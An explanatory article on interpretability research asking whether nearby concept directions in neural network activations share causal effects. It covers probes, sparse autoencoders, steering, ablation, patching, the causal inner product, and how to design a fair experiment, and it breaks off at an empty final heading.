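# Do Nearby Concept Representations Share Causal Effects? Evidence from Interventions on Neural Networks

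## Concept directions, closeness and interventions

A neural network turns an input into an output through long lists of numbers. Many human concepts, such as sadness, the Chinese language or a person's year of birth, correspond to directions in the space of those numbers, and related concepts often have directions that lie close together. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, can change the numbers while a network runs and observe the output, which lets them test whether nearby directions have similar effects. For example, if the directions for sadness and anger lie close together in a language model, a researcher can shift the numbers towards sadness and check whether the model's writing also becomes angrier.

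There is some reason to expect nearby concept representations to share causal effects. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) found that emotion directions in language models differ mainly in valence, the scale from unpleasant to pleasant, and sadness and anger are both at the unpleasant end. It also found a weaker axis, arousal, which separates agitated states like anger from subdued ones like sadness. How much pushing a model towards sadness also affects anger depends on how the rest of the network uses each axis, so representations that are close inside the network need not have similar effects on the output.

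### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a vector of numbers called its activations. In Meta's Llama-2-7B, which has seven billion parameters, that vector has 4,096 entries.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers exchange information through the residual stream: one running vector per token, which each layer reads and adds to. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the step at layer ℓ, in simplified form, as

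h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Attention brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that transforms the information already at each token, working on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into logits, one score for each possible next token, and then into probabilities. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can also add a vector to it, and the later layers process that vector like any other contribution.

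A concept direction is a vector in this space that researchers take to stand for one concept. The idea rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which in its strong form states that activations are roughly a weighted sum of such directions, one for each concept present. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings. They note that networks store some concepts along curved surfaces, and they warn that a direction that controls refusal, for example, may be only one of several structures that represent refusal.

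### Getting a direction for a concept

A linear probe is a classifier trained on activations from inputs with and without the concept. For each activation h, the probe uses w·h + b to predict whether the input contains the concept, where the weight vector w and the constant b are fitted to the training data. The fitted w serves as the concept direction.

The difference-in-means vector needs no fitting:

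v = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it)

In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) built such vectors for Moshi, an open speech model that listens and talks at the same time. For each emotion, Kuli ran 800 recordings through the model, averaged the activations and subtracted the average for neutral speech.

Both methods start from a concept that the researcher has chosen. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from unlabelled activations. It is a small network with an encoder, which turns h into a long list of mostly zero values z₁, z₂, …, and a decoder, which rebuilds h as a sum:

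h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

The standard version is trained to minimise the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on the size of the z values, so that only a few are active on any one input. Each unit i is called an SAE feature. The encoder determines when the feature is active, and the feature then adds to the rebuilt vector along its decoder direction dᵢ. People or other models label each feature based on the texts that activate it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) uses an SAE with 16,384 features for one layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The rebuilt activations have a mean cosine of 0.89 to the originals.

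The methods can return quite different vectors for the same concept, even when they detect it about equally well. A claim that two concepts are close is therefore a claim about two vectors obtained by a particular method.

### Measuring closeness

The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths. At one layer of the language model studied in *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026), the cosine similarity between the concept directions for happy and joyful is 0.97, for afraid and scared 0.94, and for optimistic and upset −0.83.

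Intermediate cosine values need a baseline for comparison. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost orthogonal; with 2,048 dimensions, their cosine is typically only about 0.02 away from zero. Compared with that, nearly any pair of emotions looks related. Kuli used a stricter comparison, building each emotion's direction twice from separate halves of the ten speakers. The two angry directions had a cosine of 0.65, only slightly higher than the 0.60 between angry and surprise directions from different speakers.

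Another common measure is the distance between centroids, the average activations for each concept. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the two centroids and the researcher subtracts the same baseline μ₀ from both to get directions v₁ and v₂, the baseline cancels and

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² = ‖v₁‖² + ‖v₂‖² − 2‖v₁‖ ‖v₂‖ cos(v₁, v₂)

So distance mixes angle with length, and the two measures can rank pairs differently. Vectors of length 1 and 5 that point the same way have cosine 1 and centroids 4 apart. Two vectors of length 1 at a right angle have cosine 0 and centroids only 1.4 apart. (Some work uses centroids for another purpose. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, measure how far a single activation lies from the average for correct answers and from the average for incorrect ones, and this detects errors about as well as a trained probe. It is a distance from an input to a concept.)

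### Steering, ablation and patching

Steering adds a multiple of a concept direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, added a direction from English to Chinese at layer 17 of Qwen 3.5-2B, a small open model. The share of Chinese characters in the model's replies to English prompts rose from 0 to 95%. The strength α matters because a large α can reduce the text to repetition. Controls also matter. At layer 18, with a larger α, the language direction gave 99% Chinese characters, while random directions of the same size gave 3%.

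Directional ablation removes the component along a direction and leaves everything at right angles to it alone. For a v of length 1,

h′ = h − (v·h)v

Srivastav used a variant of directional ablation that sets the component along the direction to its average value instead of zero. On Chinese prompts, ablating the language direction at Qwen's last layer cut the share of Chinese characters in the output from 89% to 18%, and the model mostly switched to English. The matching operation for an SAE feature subtracts only that feature's contribution, zᵢdᵢ. It leaves in place what neighbouring features contributed along the same direction, which directional ablation would also remove.

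Patching replaces part of the activations on one input, the base, with the same part from another input, the source. Researchers can patch a whole layer or a single direction. In the single-direction case, with v again of length 1,

h′ = h(base) + (v·h(source) − v·h(base)) v

For example, *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) takes a prompt about someone born in the 1920s, replaces the birth-year component of its activations with the one from a prompt about someone born in the 1980s, and checks whether the predicted decade moves towards the 1980s. The model produced each patched value on a real input, which a large steering push does not guarantee. However, the combination of that value with the rest of the first prompt's activations may still be new to the model.

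### Two meanings of "functionally related"

Studies that connect closeness with function often treat two relations, cross-effects and effect similarity, as one. A cross-effect is a change in concept B caused by intervening on concept A, as when pushing a model towards sadness raises anger. Researchers can measure it in the model's behaviour or in its later activations. Effect similarity is the degree to which intervening on A and intervening on B change the output in similar ways, usually measured as the cosine between the two changes in logits.

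An invented example shows that either can hold without the other. Two models have only three words in their vocabulary, and the logit of "furious" is the measure of anger. Steering changes the logits as follows.

| | awful | tears | furious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, towards sadness | +4 | +1 | 0 |
| Model 1, towards anger | +4 | 0 | +1 |
| Model 2, towards sadness | 0 | +4 | +1 |
| Model 2, towards anger | +4 | 0 | +1 |

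In model 1, steering towards anger and steering towards sadness both mostly raise the logit of "awful", so their effect similarity is 16/17, or 0.94. But steering towards sadness does not change the anger score. In model 2, steering towards sadness raises the anger score exactly as much as steering towards anger does, but the effect similarity is 1/17, or 0.06, because the two interventions otherwise promote different words. The measure also matters, because if anger were the probability of "furious" instead of its logit, steering towards sadness in model 1 would lower it, as "awful" and "tears" would take a larger share of the probability.

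Both relations occur in Moshi, where the directions for angry, happy and surprise lie close together. Kuli had the model speak 720 neutral sentences under each kind of steering and scored the audio with an emotion classifier. Steering towards angry raised the angry score from 0.001 to 0.177, but it also had a cross-effect, raising the happy score from 0.163 to 0.328, so happy still scored higher than angry. Steering towards surprise also left happy ahead of surprise, with a happy score of 0.463.

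Kuli reports no logits, so effect similarity must be measured from the classifier's scores. Treating the changes in the five reported scores (the four emotions and neutral) as vectors gives a cosine of about 0.92 between angry and surprise steering, and 0.53 between angry and sad steering. Much of this similarity arises because steering towards any of the four emotions lowers the neutral score. Without the neutral score, the cosines are 0.65 and −0.13.

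Steering Moshi towards sad raised the angry score only from 0.001 to 0.008. This is weak evidence on whether nearby concepts share causal effects, because the sad direction in Moshi is far from the others and the result comes from only one compressed model and one classifier.

### Decoding and use

Recorded activations alone, however many, cannot settle whether two concepts share effects. The cosine between concept directions and the accuracy of a probe both describe how activations vary across inputs. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) places such findings on the lowest rung of the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates association (do A and B go together?) from intervention (does changing A change B?) and from counterfactuals about a single case. In the paper's running example, activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request.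 The recorded data cannot show whether that layer drives the refusal or an earlier layer encodes something else that affects both the layer's activations and the refusal.

A probe can decode a concept from the activations along a direction that the model never uses. Emneby and colleagues fitted probes for birth year on 8,000 prompts in Llama-2-7B. An ordinary least-squares probe, which has no penalty on large weights, decoded the year best. When they patched along its direction, the error between the predicted decade and the source person's decade was 13.7 (in squared decades), the same as with no intervention. A probe with a penalty decoded the year less well, but patching along its direction reduced the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 achieved with a direction trained for the intervention.

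Their explanation is short. Along each principal component of the activations, the probe's weight is

w = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where λ is the strength of the penalty and n the number of examples. With λ = 0, a component that hardly varies gets a huge weight from even a tiny chance covariance, and the probe ends up pointing where the model does nothing. Overfitting may flatter the plain probe in Llama, since Emneby and colleagues fitted and scored it on the same prompts. They found the same split, however, in a toy transformer where they could list every possible short input and sampling noise played no part.

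Closeness to a direction that affects the model's output does not guarantee that a feature affects it either. Tiwari and colleagues took a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and ranked SAE features first by how strongly their decoder directions align with it, and then by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer is to each feature. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Ablating the shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Ablating features that only aligned with the probe flipped 6%, against 1% for random features, though it shifted the probe's output far more. The gap shrinks to 12% against 8.5% on statements held out from the ranking, so alignment gives some, but not much, information about whether the model uses a feature.

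The opposite mismatch also occurs. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that a probe could easily read the count from the final-layer activations of image patches containing objects, but patching those activations had little effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the count was hard to read from the activations of those image patches, yet patching them changed the answer.

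Intervention results can also be misleading. Barez and colleagues point out that if ablation changes nothing, the model may hold the same information elsewhere. A steering vector may work by changing several features at once or by acting through a pathway that the model does not normally use. A successful intervention therefore supports a claim only about that edit, at that layer, on the inputs tested.

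## What closeness implies about effects, in theory

If two concept directions overlap, every edit along one of them also changes the activation's projection on the other, meaning how far it extends in that direction. Let a and b be directions of length 1 for concepts A and B. Steering towards A turns h into h + αa, so the projection on b becomes

b·(h + αa) = b·h + α cos(a, b)

With a cosine of 0.6 and α = 4, the projection on b rises by 2.4 before any later layer has run. The output of a linear probe for B with weight vector b would rise by the same amount in any network, even an untrained one. So a higher probe reading at the layer where the push is applied is no evidence of how the network uses the two concepts.

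For directional ablation, h′ = h − (a·h)a, and the same step gives

b·h′ = b·h − (a·h) cos(a, b)

Ablating A changes the projection on b by an amount that depends on the input. With a cosine of 0.6, the projection falls by 3 when a·h = 5 and doesn't change when a·h = 0. Even an input that contains only B loses part of it. If h = βb, then a·h = β cos(a, b), and ablating A reduces the projection on b from β to β(1 − cos²(a, b)), a loss of 36% at a cosine of 0.6 and 81% at 0.9. Single-direction patching and subtracting an SAE feature follow the same rule, in which an edit that moves h by δ along a moves the projection on b by δ cos(a, b).

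Directions at right angles do not interfere in this way, but they can still carry the same information. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a toy language in which "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. One axis of the activations encodes which verb comes next, and another at right angles to it encodes singular or plural. Erasing the singular-plural axis leaves the verb axis unchanged. Singular or plural can still be inferred from the verb, so all 0.88 bits of information about that distinction remain.

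The effect of a push on the output depends on later layers. Any direction a can be split into a part along another direction b and a part along some direction c at right angles to b. If the cosine between a and b is 0.6, pushing by 4 along a is the same as pushing by 2.4 along b and by 3.2 along c. The push along c can strengthen, cancel or outweigh the effect of the push along b.

### Three similarities between SAE features

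Let F be the function that the later layers compute, from the activations at one layer to the logits. Its Jacobian J is the matrix that turns a small change δh in the activations into the approximate change in the logits, Jδh. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, use J to relate the closeness of SAE features to their effects. For features with activations zⱼ and decoder directions dⱼ of length 1, they define three similarities:

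decoder similarity = dⱼ·dₖ

activation similarity = E[zⱼzₖ] / √(E[zⱼ²] E[zₖ²])

causal similarity = E[eⱼ·eₖ] / √(E‖eⱼ‖² E‖eₖ‖²)

E is the average over inputs, and eⱼ = F(h − zⱼdⱼ) − F(h) is the change in the logits from subtracting feature j's contribution. All three similarities are cosines. Decoder similarity compares the two features' directions, and causal similarity compares their logit changes across inputs. Activation similarity, or co-activation, compares their activations across inputs, and it cannot be negative because activations never are. The definitions are meant for features from two different SAEs, but they work equally well for two features of one SAE.

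Decoder similarity and co-activation can vary independently, even when the SAE reconstructs the activations perfectly. Two constructions prove this. First, suppose all activations lie on one line, h = zg. Give two features the same decoder direction g, and let one be active when z is at most 2 and the other when z is above 2. Their decoder similarity is 1 and their co-activation is 0. Now suppose h = z(g₁ + g₂), with g₁ and g₂ at right angles, and let two features with decoders g₁ and g₂ both have activation z. Their decoder similarity is 0 and their co-activation is 1. These constructions show what is possible under the definitions, but training may produce something very different. In the second construction, the standard SAE penalty would favour merging the two features into one along g₁ + g₂, which gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of 1.4z instead of 2z.

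The link to effects comes from a first-order approximation, eⱼ ≈ −zⱼJdⱼ. If J is the same for every input, Jdⱼ and Jdₖ are fixed vectors and can leave the average:

E[(zⱼJdⱼ)·(zₖJdₖ)] = E[zⱼzₖ] (Jdⱼ·Jdₖ)

The terms in the denominator separate in the same way, as E[zⱼ²] ‖Jdⱼ‖², and dividing gives

first-order causal similarity = co-activation × cos(Jdⱼ, Jdₖ)

Decoder similarity does not appear in this formula and matters only as far as J preserves the angle between dⱼ and dₖ. Causal similarity cannot exceed co-activation, because a cosine is at most 1. Two features with identical decoder directions and a co-activation of 0.1 have a causal similarity of at most 0.1, since removing an inactive feature changes nothing. A low causal similarity may therefore mean only that two features are active on different inputs, even if pushing activations along either direction would have the same effect.

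In a transformer, J depends on the input because attention, the MLPs and normalisation are all nonlinear. The product Jdⱼ·Jdₖ therefore has to stay inside the average, so the factorisation and the bound both fail. For example, take two equally common inputs and two features with the same decoder direction d. Feature j has activations 1 and 3 on the two inputs, and feature k has 1 and 0, so their co-activation is 0.32. If d has no effect on the logits for the second input, only the first input contributes to the effects, so the causal similarity is 1. Suvorikova and colleagues prove a replacement bound that weights each input in proportion to how strongly the two directions affect its logits. In this example, the new bound equals 1. The sign of Jdⱼ·Jdₖ can also change between inputs, so causal similarity may be near zero even when the effects agree on half the inputs and oppose each other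 on the rest.

Large edits introduce another error. If the curvature of F is bounded along the whole path of the edit, the gap between exact and first-order causal similarity is at most proportional to the size of the edit. Checking the curvature only at the starting point is not enough. For F(u) = u + Ku³, the curvature at u = 0 is zero, but removing one unit from there changes the output by −1 − K instead of the predicted −1. The paper's main experiments compare SAEs by co-activation, not causal similarity, so they do not test how accurate the first-order formula is in a real model.

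### Adding a fixed vector on every input

Steering usually adds the same vector whatever the input. In the notation above, that is a feature whose activation is a constant α. For two steering vectors αa and βb, the co-activation factor is

E[αβ] / √(E[α²] E[β²]) = αβ / (αβ) = 1

for positive α and β, so it drops out. To first order, effect similarity is then cos(Ja, Jb). The result carries over to a J that varies with the input, because a and b are constant and can leave the average even though J cannot:

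effect similarity = aᵀM̄b / √(aᵀM̄a · bᵀM̄b), where M̄ = E[JᵀJ]

This is again a cosine between a and b, but with angles measured using M̄ instead of the ordinary dot product. So for small pushes, closeness predicts effect similarity when it is measured with M̄. Ordinary cosine similarity gives the same answer for every pair only if M̄ scales all directions equally.

Directional ablation keeps a factor of its own. It removes a·h, which varies with the input and can be negative. With a constant J, the effect similarity of ablating a and ablating b is cos(Ja, Jb) multiplied by

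E[(a·h)(b·h)] / √(E[(a·h)²] E[(b·h)²])

This factor is negative if inputs with a positive projection on a tend to have a negative projection on b. With a factor of −0.5, for example, two directions whose steering effects have a cosine of 0.8 would have ablation effects with a cosine of −0.4. So even in a linear network, two directions can have similar effects under steering and dissimilar effects under ablation.

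Two small examples show how far ordinary cosine and effect similarity can diverge. Take activations with two entries and the directions a = (1, 0) and b = (0.9, 0.436), whose cosine is 0.90. Let the later layers shrink the first entry to a tenth and keep the second, so J = diag(0.1, 1). Then

Ja = (0.1, 0) and Jb = (0.09, 0.436)

and the cosine between the effects is 0.09/0.445, or about 0.20. Nearly everything the directions share lies along an entry that the later layers almost ignore. Now take the orthogonal directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the output be a single number, the sum of the two entries, so J = [1 1]. Both directions raise the output by exactly 1, and their effects are identical.

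The sum example also shows a weakness of the measure. When the output is one number, such as an anger score, any two directions that change it have an effect cosine of either 1 or −1, so effect similarity is informative only if the output has many entries.

Suvorikova and colleagues take the divergence to its limit. Let u and v be orthogonal directions of length 1, with Ju = 0, and take the directions u + 0.1v and u − 0.1v, scaled to length 1. Their cosine is 0.98 and their effects are exactly opposite. These effects are also weak, about a tenth of what v alone would produce, and that is no accident. If σ is the largest effect that any direction of length 1 can have, then

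‖Ja − Jb‖ ≤ σ‖a − b‖ = σ√(2 − 2 cos(a, b))

At a cosine of 0.98, the two effects can differ by at most 0.2σ. If the size of a's effect is half of σ, the cosine between the two effects must be at least 0.92. If the size of a's effect is a tenth of σ, as in the diag(0.1, 1) example, the inequality permits even opposite effects. Closeness therefore implies similar effects only for directions that the later layers respond to strongly. The number of such directions depends on how unequal the responses are. *FishBack* (2026), a paper on steering, reports that they are highly unequal.

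*FishBack* measures the response in probabilities instead of logits. The difference matters because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Two directions that mainly shift all logits together have an effect cosine near 1, whatever they do to the choice of the next token. The paper uses the matrix G = JᵀHJ, where J now runs only to the model's last vector before the logits, and H describes how sensitive the probabilities are to that vector. To second order, an edit δh moves the predicted distribution by ½ δhᵀGδh, measured as KL divergence, a standard gap between two distributions. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) argues for the same kind of measure on the ground that two activations with the same output distribution should count as zero apart, however large the ordinary distance between them. (*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural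 Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) applies a similar construction to concepts stored along curves.)

### The causal inner product

Computing a Jacobian for every input is costly, and J describes one model's outputs without reference to what the concepts mean. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, looked for a measure of closeness that respects meaning. They worked at the last layer, where a language model's probabilities have a simple form:

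P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

Here λ(x) is the final vector for the context x and γ(y) is a vector for the word y. A concept W then has two directions. The unembedding direction γ̄(W) is the direction from word to word, for instance from γ("king") to γ("queen") for male⇒female. The embedding direction λ̄(W) is the one to add to λ(x) in order to change the concept. Adding cλ̄(W) changes the log-odds between two words that differ only in another concept Z by an amount proportional to

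c λ̄(W)·γ̄(Z)

The cross-effect of W on Z depends on the angle between W's embedding direction and Z's unembedding direction. Researchers who compare two steering vectors or two probes measure a different angle.

Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if each can take any value regardless of the other's value. English⇒French and male⇒female are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because a word cannot move to French and to Russian independently. The definition depends on which combinations are possible, not on how often they occur in text.

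They object to ordinary cosine because the training objective does not determine it. Multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix A, and every context vector by the inverse of A's transpose, leaves each product λ(x)·γ(y) unchanged. The model's predictions and training loss therefore stay the same, but the angles between word vectors can change. For the unembedding directions (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.436) from the earlier example, A = diag(0.1, 1) lowers the cosine from 0.90 to 0.20. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes more generally that the hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

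To choose among the possible measures, Park and colleagues require that causally separable concepts come out orthogonal. An inner product (a generalised dot product) with that property is a causal inner product. They cannot check every pair of concepts, so they add an assumption: for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing the value of W says little about the value of a separable Z. Learning that a random word is French, for example, hardly helps in guessing whether it refers to a man or a woman. From this they arrive at

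⟨γ̄(W), γ̄(Z)⟩ = γ̄(W)ᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄(Z)

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors across the vocabulary. The inverse covariance reduces the weight of directions in which word vectors vary a lot, an operation known as whitening. It also removes the ambiguity, because A changes the covariance to A Cov(γ) Aᵀ and then cancels out of the formula. Finally, the theory gives λ̄(W) = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄(W), so the causal inner product of W and Z equals λ̄(W)·γ̄(Z), the quantity that governs the cross-effect. Within this framework, closeness and cross-effect are the same thing. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes the implied promise as an ideal case, in which steering one concept causes no unintended interference with the others.

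Park and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-2-7B with 27 concepts, most of them grammatical, such as noun⇒plural. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal, but the verb concepts formed one related group and the language-pair concepts formed another. They then intervened on 15 contexts that should continue with "king". Adding the male⇒female direction raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" but did not change the log-odds of "King" over "king". After "Long live the", adding enough of this direction made "queen" the most likely next word.

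Ordinary cosine also did fairly well in Llama-2, with two exceptions. Frequent⇒infrequent had a high cosine with many concepts separable from it, and English⇒French had a low cosine with the other language pairs. In Gemma-2B, cosine failed to capture meaning, while the causal inner product still worked. How much the choice of measure matters therefore varies by model.

The near-zero values are weaker evidence than they look. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that whitening makes almost everything almost orthogonal. With no more words than dimensions, it can make all word vectors exactly orthogonal, and even an arbitrary grouping of words then passes the test. Real vocabularies are larger, but in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions unrelated vectors are nearly orthogonal anyway. Golechha and colleagues ran the code from a follow-up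 paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), and found near-orthogonality for joy and sadness, for categories filled with random objects, and for the word vectors of an untrained model. The joy and sadness result depends on their expectation that the two should be opposites. The other two results don't, and they show that we should expect orthogonality by default after whitening.

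The same doubt applies to *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which found 28 contrasts between languages in three models largely separable under the causal inner product. Clearly non-zero values, such as those among the language pairs in Llama-2, are more informative. Likewise, in the "king" experiment, chance does not explain the gain for "queen", but "King" not gaining on "king" proves little, since most random pushes would also have little effect on that pair.

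The assumptions also limit the theory. The orthogonality requirement and the random-word assumption leave one free number per dimension, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing these numbers, so they set them all to 1. They also define a concept through pairs of single words. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) objects that truthfulness has no such pairs and that one pair can fit several concepts, as "king" and "queen" differ in gender, first letter and rank in a pack of cards. Finally, the theory covers only the last layer, and Park and colleagues leave intermediate layers, where researchers often steer, to future work. That gap is easy to overlook because, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a substantial fraction of papers assume the hypothesis to justify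 probes, SAEs and steering vectors.

### Where orthogonality comes from

If training does not determine angles, it is odd that ordinary cosine works at all in Llama-2. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation based on a simplified model of text, in which each word corresponds to exactly one combination of yes-or-no concepts. A context fixes some of the concepts, and the language model has to predict the rest. A graph records which concepts depend on each other.

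Their orthogonality theorem covers two concepts i and j with no path between them in the graph, and it assumes that every combination of concepts can occur and that the model has learned the relevant probabilities exactly. Because i and j are unrelated, learning the value of j leaves the odds of i unchanged. The log-odds of i in a given context are the dot product of the context vector with the difference between two word vectors that differ only in i. If revealing j leaves that product unchanged, then

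(context vector with j known − context vector with j unknown)·(word vector with i − word vector without i) = 0

So the context direction for j is orthogonal to the word direction for i. Park and colleagues' cross-effect uses the same pairing. This orthogonality alone does not determine the angle between two word directions. To determine that angle, Jiang and colleagues need each concept's context direction and word direction to coincide.

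They prove that gradient descent, the standard training method, pushes a concept's context and word directions together. The proof covers a simplified part of the training problem, with one concept, an exponential loss, and starting vectors that are orthogonal and equally long. In simulations with 3 to 7 concepts and without that condition on the starting vectors, the average cosine between the two directions was 0.97 to 0.99. When the two directions coincide for every concept, the ordinary cosine between concepts gives their cross-effect at the last layer, up to scale, without whitening.

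The converse of the theorem does not hold, however. In the simulations, concepts that depended on each other also tended to become nearly orthogonal, given enough dimensions. Jiang and colleagues suggest that making some continuations nearly impossible requires long vectors, while fitting the training data often requires small dot products between different concepts. Long vectors with small dot products have cosines near zero. An angle near 90 degrees is therefore poor evidence that two concepts are unrelated in the data.

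In Llama-2-7B, context and word directions match only partially. For French⇒Spanish, Jiang and colleagues compared the average difference between translated sentences with the word directions of all 27 concepts. The average was closer to the directions for the matching and similar concepts than to the others, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues also warn that a word may not correspond to exactly one combination of concepts in practice, and that an abstract concept may need more than one direction. So even at Llama-2's last layer, ordinary cosine can be only a rough guide to cross-effects.

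## Designing a fair test

Theory doesn't establish how well closeness predicts cross-effects at the layers where researchers usually steer, so answering the question requires an experiment. In the basic design, researchers steer towards each of several concepts in turn and measure all of them every time. If closeness predicts cross-effects, the other concepts closest to the target should change the most.

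1. Choose the concepts before looking at any effects, and include some pairs that should be close and some that should be distant. Each concept needs its own measure, such as a score for anger in the model's replies.
2. Extract one direction per concept, with the same method, layer and prompt format for all of them and enough examples for the directions to settle. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis, found that 150 pairs of examples were enough for most of 36 behaviours. The resulting vectors had a cosine above 0.95 with vectors from 500 pairs.
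3. Fix the layer and strength on separate prompts, looking only at text quality and at how well each direction changes its own concept. Anyone who picks the strength after seeing the cross-effects can find almost any pattern. All the steering vectors should have the same length, because a longer one would change everything more.
4. Fill the cross-effect matrix. The entry for steering towards concept i and measuring concept j is

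   Cᵢⱼ = mean over test prompts of (score for j with steering − score for j without it)

The diagonal holds each direction's effect on its own concept. Dividing each column by the spread of its score in unsteered text puts the columns on a common scale.
5. Correlate the off-diagonal entries with the cosines between the directions. Including the diagonal would almost guarantee a correlation, because each direction has a cosine of 1 with itself and usually affects its own concept most.

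Cross-effects can differ by direction. For example, steering towards sadness may raise anger even if steering towards anger leaves sadness unchanged. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can predict at best the average of Cᵢⱼ and Cⱼᵢ.

Researchers can study effect similarity instead by replacing C with the cosines between the logit changes. In either version, a correlation can be present or absent for reasons that have little to do with how the network uses neighbouring concepts.

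### Overlap between the directions

To find out whether B changes only because A's direction a overlaps with B's direction b, researchers can repeat the run with a made orthogonal to b. If a and b have length 1 and a cosine of 0.6, subtracting 0.6b from a leaves a vector of length √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8, so the new direction is

a⊥ = (a − 0.6b) / 0.8

The direction a⊥ has a cosine of 0 with b and 0.8 with a. A push of 4 along a is the sum of a push of 2.4 along b and a push of 3.2 along a⊥. Running these two pushes separately shows the effect of each. A push of 4 along a⊥ would match the original push in size, but it would go a quarter further along a⊥ than the original did.

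If intervening with a⊥ still changes B, overlap with b doesn't fully explain the effect, because later layers turn something else in A's direction into B. However, b is only one estimate of B's direction, and a different set of prompts might have given an estimate that overlaps with a⊥.

If the effect vanishes, the change in B depended on the component of a along b. The original cross-effect was still real, since pushing along a did change B, and the network may still mix the two concepts in normal use. The effect may also vanish because a⊥ no longer steers at all, so researchers need to check that it still changes A.

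### Shared answers and templates

Two directions can be close because their prompts share features unrelated to the concepts. According to *AutoLexSteer* (2026), prompts with and without a concept often also differ in length, syntax, shared words or answer format. Any such difference becomes part of a difference-in-means vector, and if the prompts for two concepts differ in the same way, the cosine similarity between their vectors rises.

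Persona vectors change what kind of user a model appears to be addressing. In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) built them for Llama 2 13B Chat from yes-or-no questions such as "Do I look for evidence to support my beliefs?" They could represent an unselfish user by adding the altruistic vector, for which the matching answer was "Yes", or by subtracting the selfish vector, for which it was "No". The two versions have nearly the same meaning.

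The cosines between all these vectors nevertheless formed a checkerboard, because vectors that predicted "Yes" were more similar to one another than to vectors that predicted "No", whatever the persona. The pattern was visible at layer 5 and stronger by layer 13, where steering worked best. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared only the "Yes" versions, the personas that increase refusals began to separate from those that reduce them at layer 13, and the two groups formed clear clusters by layer 27. So which personas count as neighbours depends on whether the vectors being compared all predict the same answer.

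Two concepts can also share effects because their scores depend on the same answer. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) studied Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on a logic benchmark, where it labelled almost every inference as valid, including the contradictions. They built a steering vector from the model's successes and failures, but these coincided almost exactly with the answer labels. Steering raised accuracy on contradictions from 0 to 100% but cut accuracy on valid inferences from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the vector mostly made the model answer "contradiction". If two concepts had vectors like this one, the vectors would be close, and steering with either would raise the other concept's score whenever both scores depended on the same answer.

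Yuan and Vlachos list three possible remedies: balancing the answers in both groups of examples, swapping the labels, and removing the directions that raise the answers' logits. Another check is to change the answer encoding at test time. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), steering had an average standardised effect of 4.94 with the original encoding and 0.00 with the reversed one. If the effect had depended only on the answers' meaning or only on their encoding, it would also have been clearly positive or negative with the reversed encoding.

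Directions from different formats also give a better measure of closeness. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) builds a separate vector for each concept in open-ended English, open-ended French and multiple choice. Taking A's direction from one format and B's from another stops a shared template from inflating their cosine. Kuli compared emotion directions taken from different speakers and found that shared voices accounted for about a third of the apparent similarity between emotions.

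Comparing vectors for the same concept across prompt formats gives a baseline for comparing different concepts. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors for the same behaviours with seven kinds of prompt. The cosines between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but the seven kinds steered about equally well on average. Part of this range arises because the researchers recorded activations before the answer for some formats and at the answer itself for others. Still, because vectors for one behaviour can differ this much, a low cosine between the vectors for two concepts is weak evidence that the concepts are unrelated.

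### General damage

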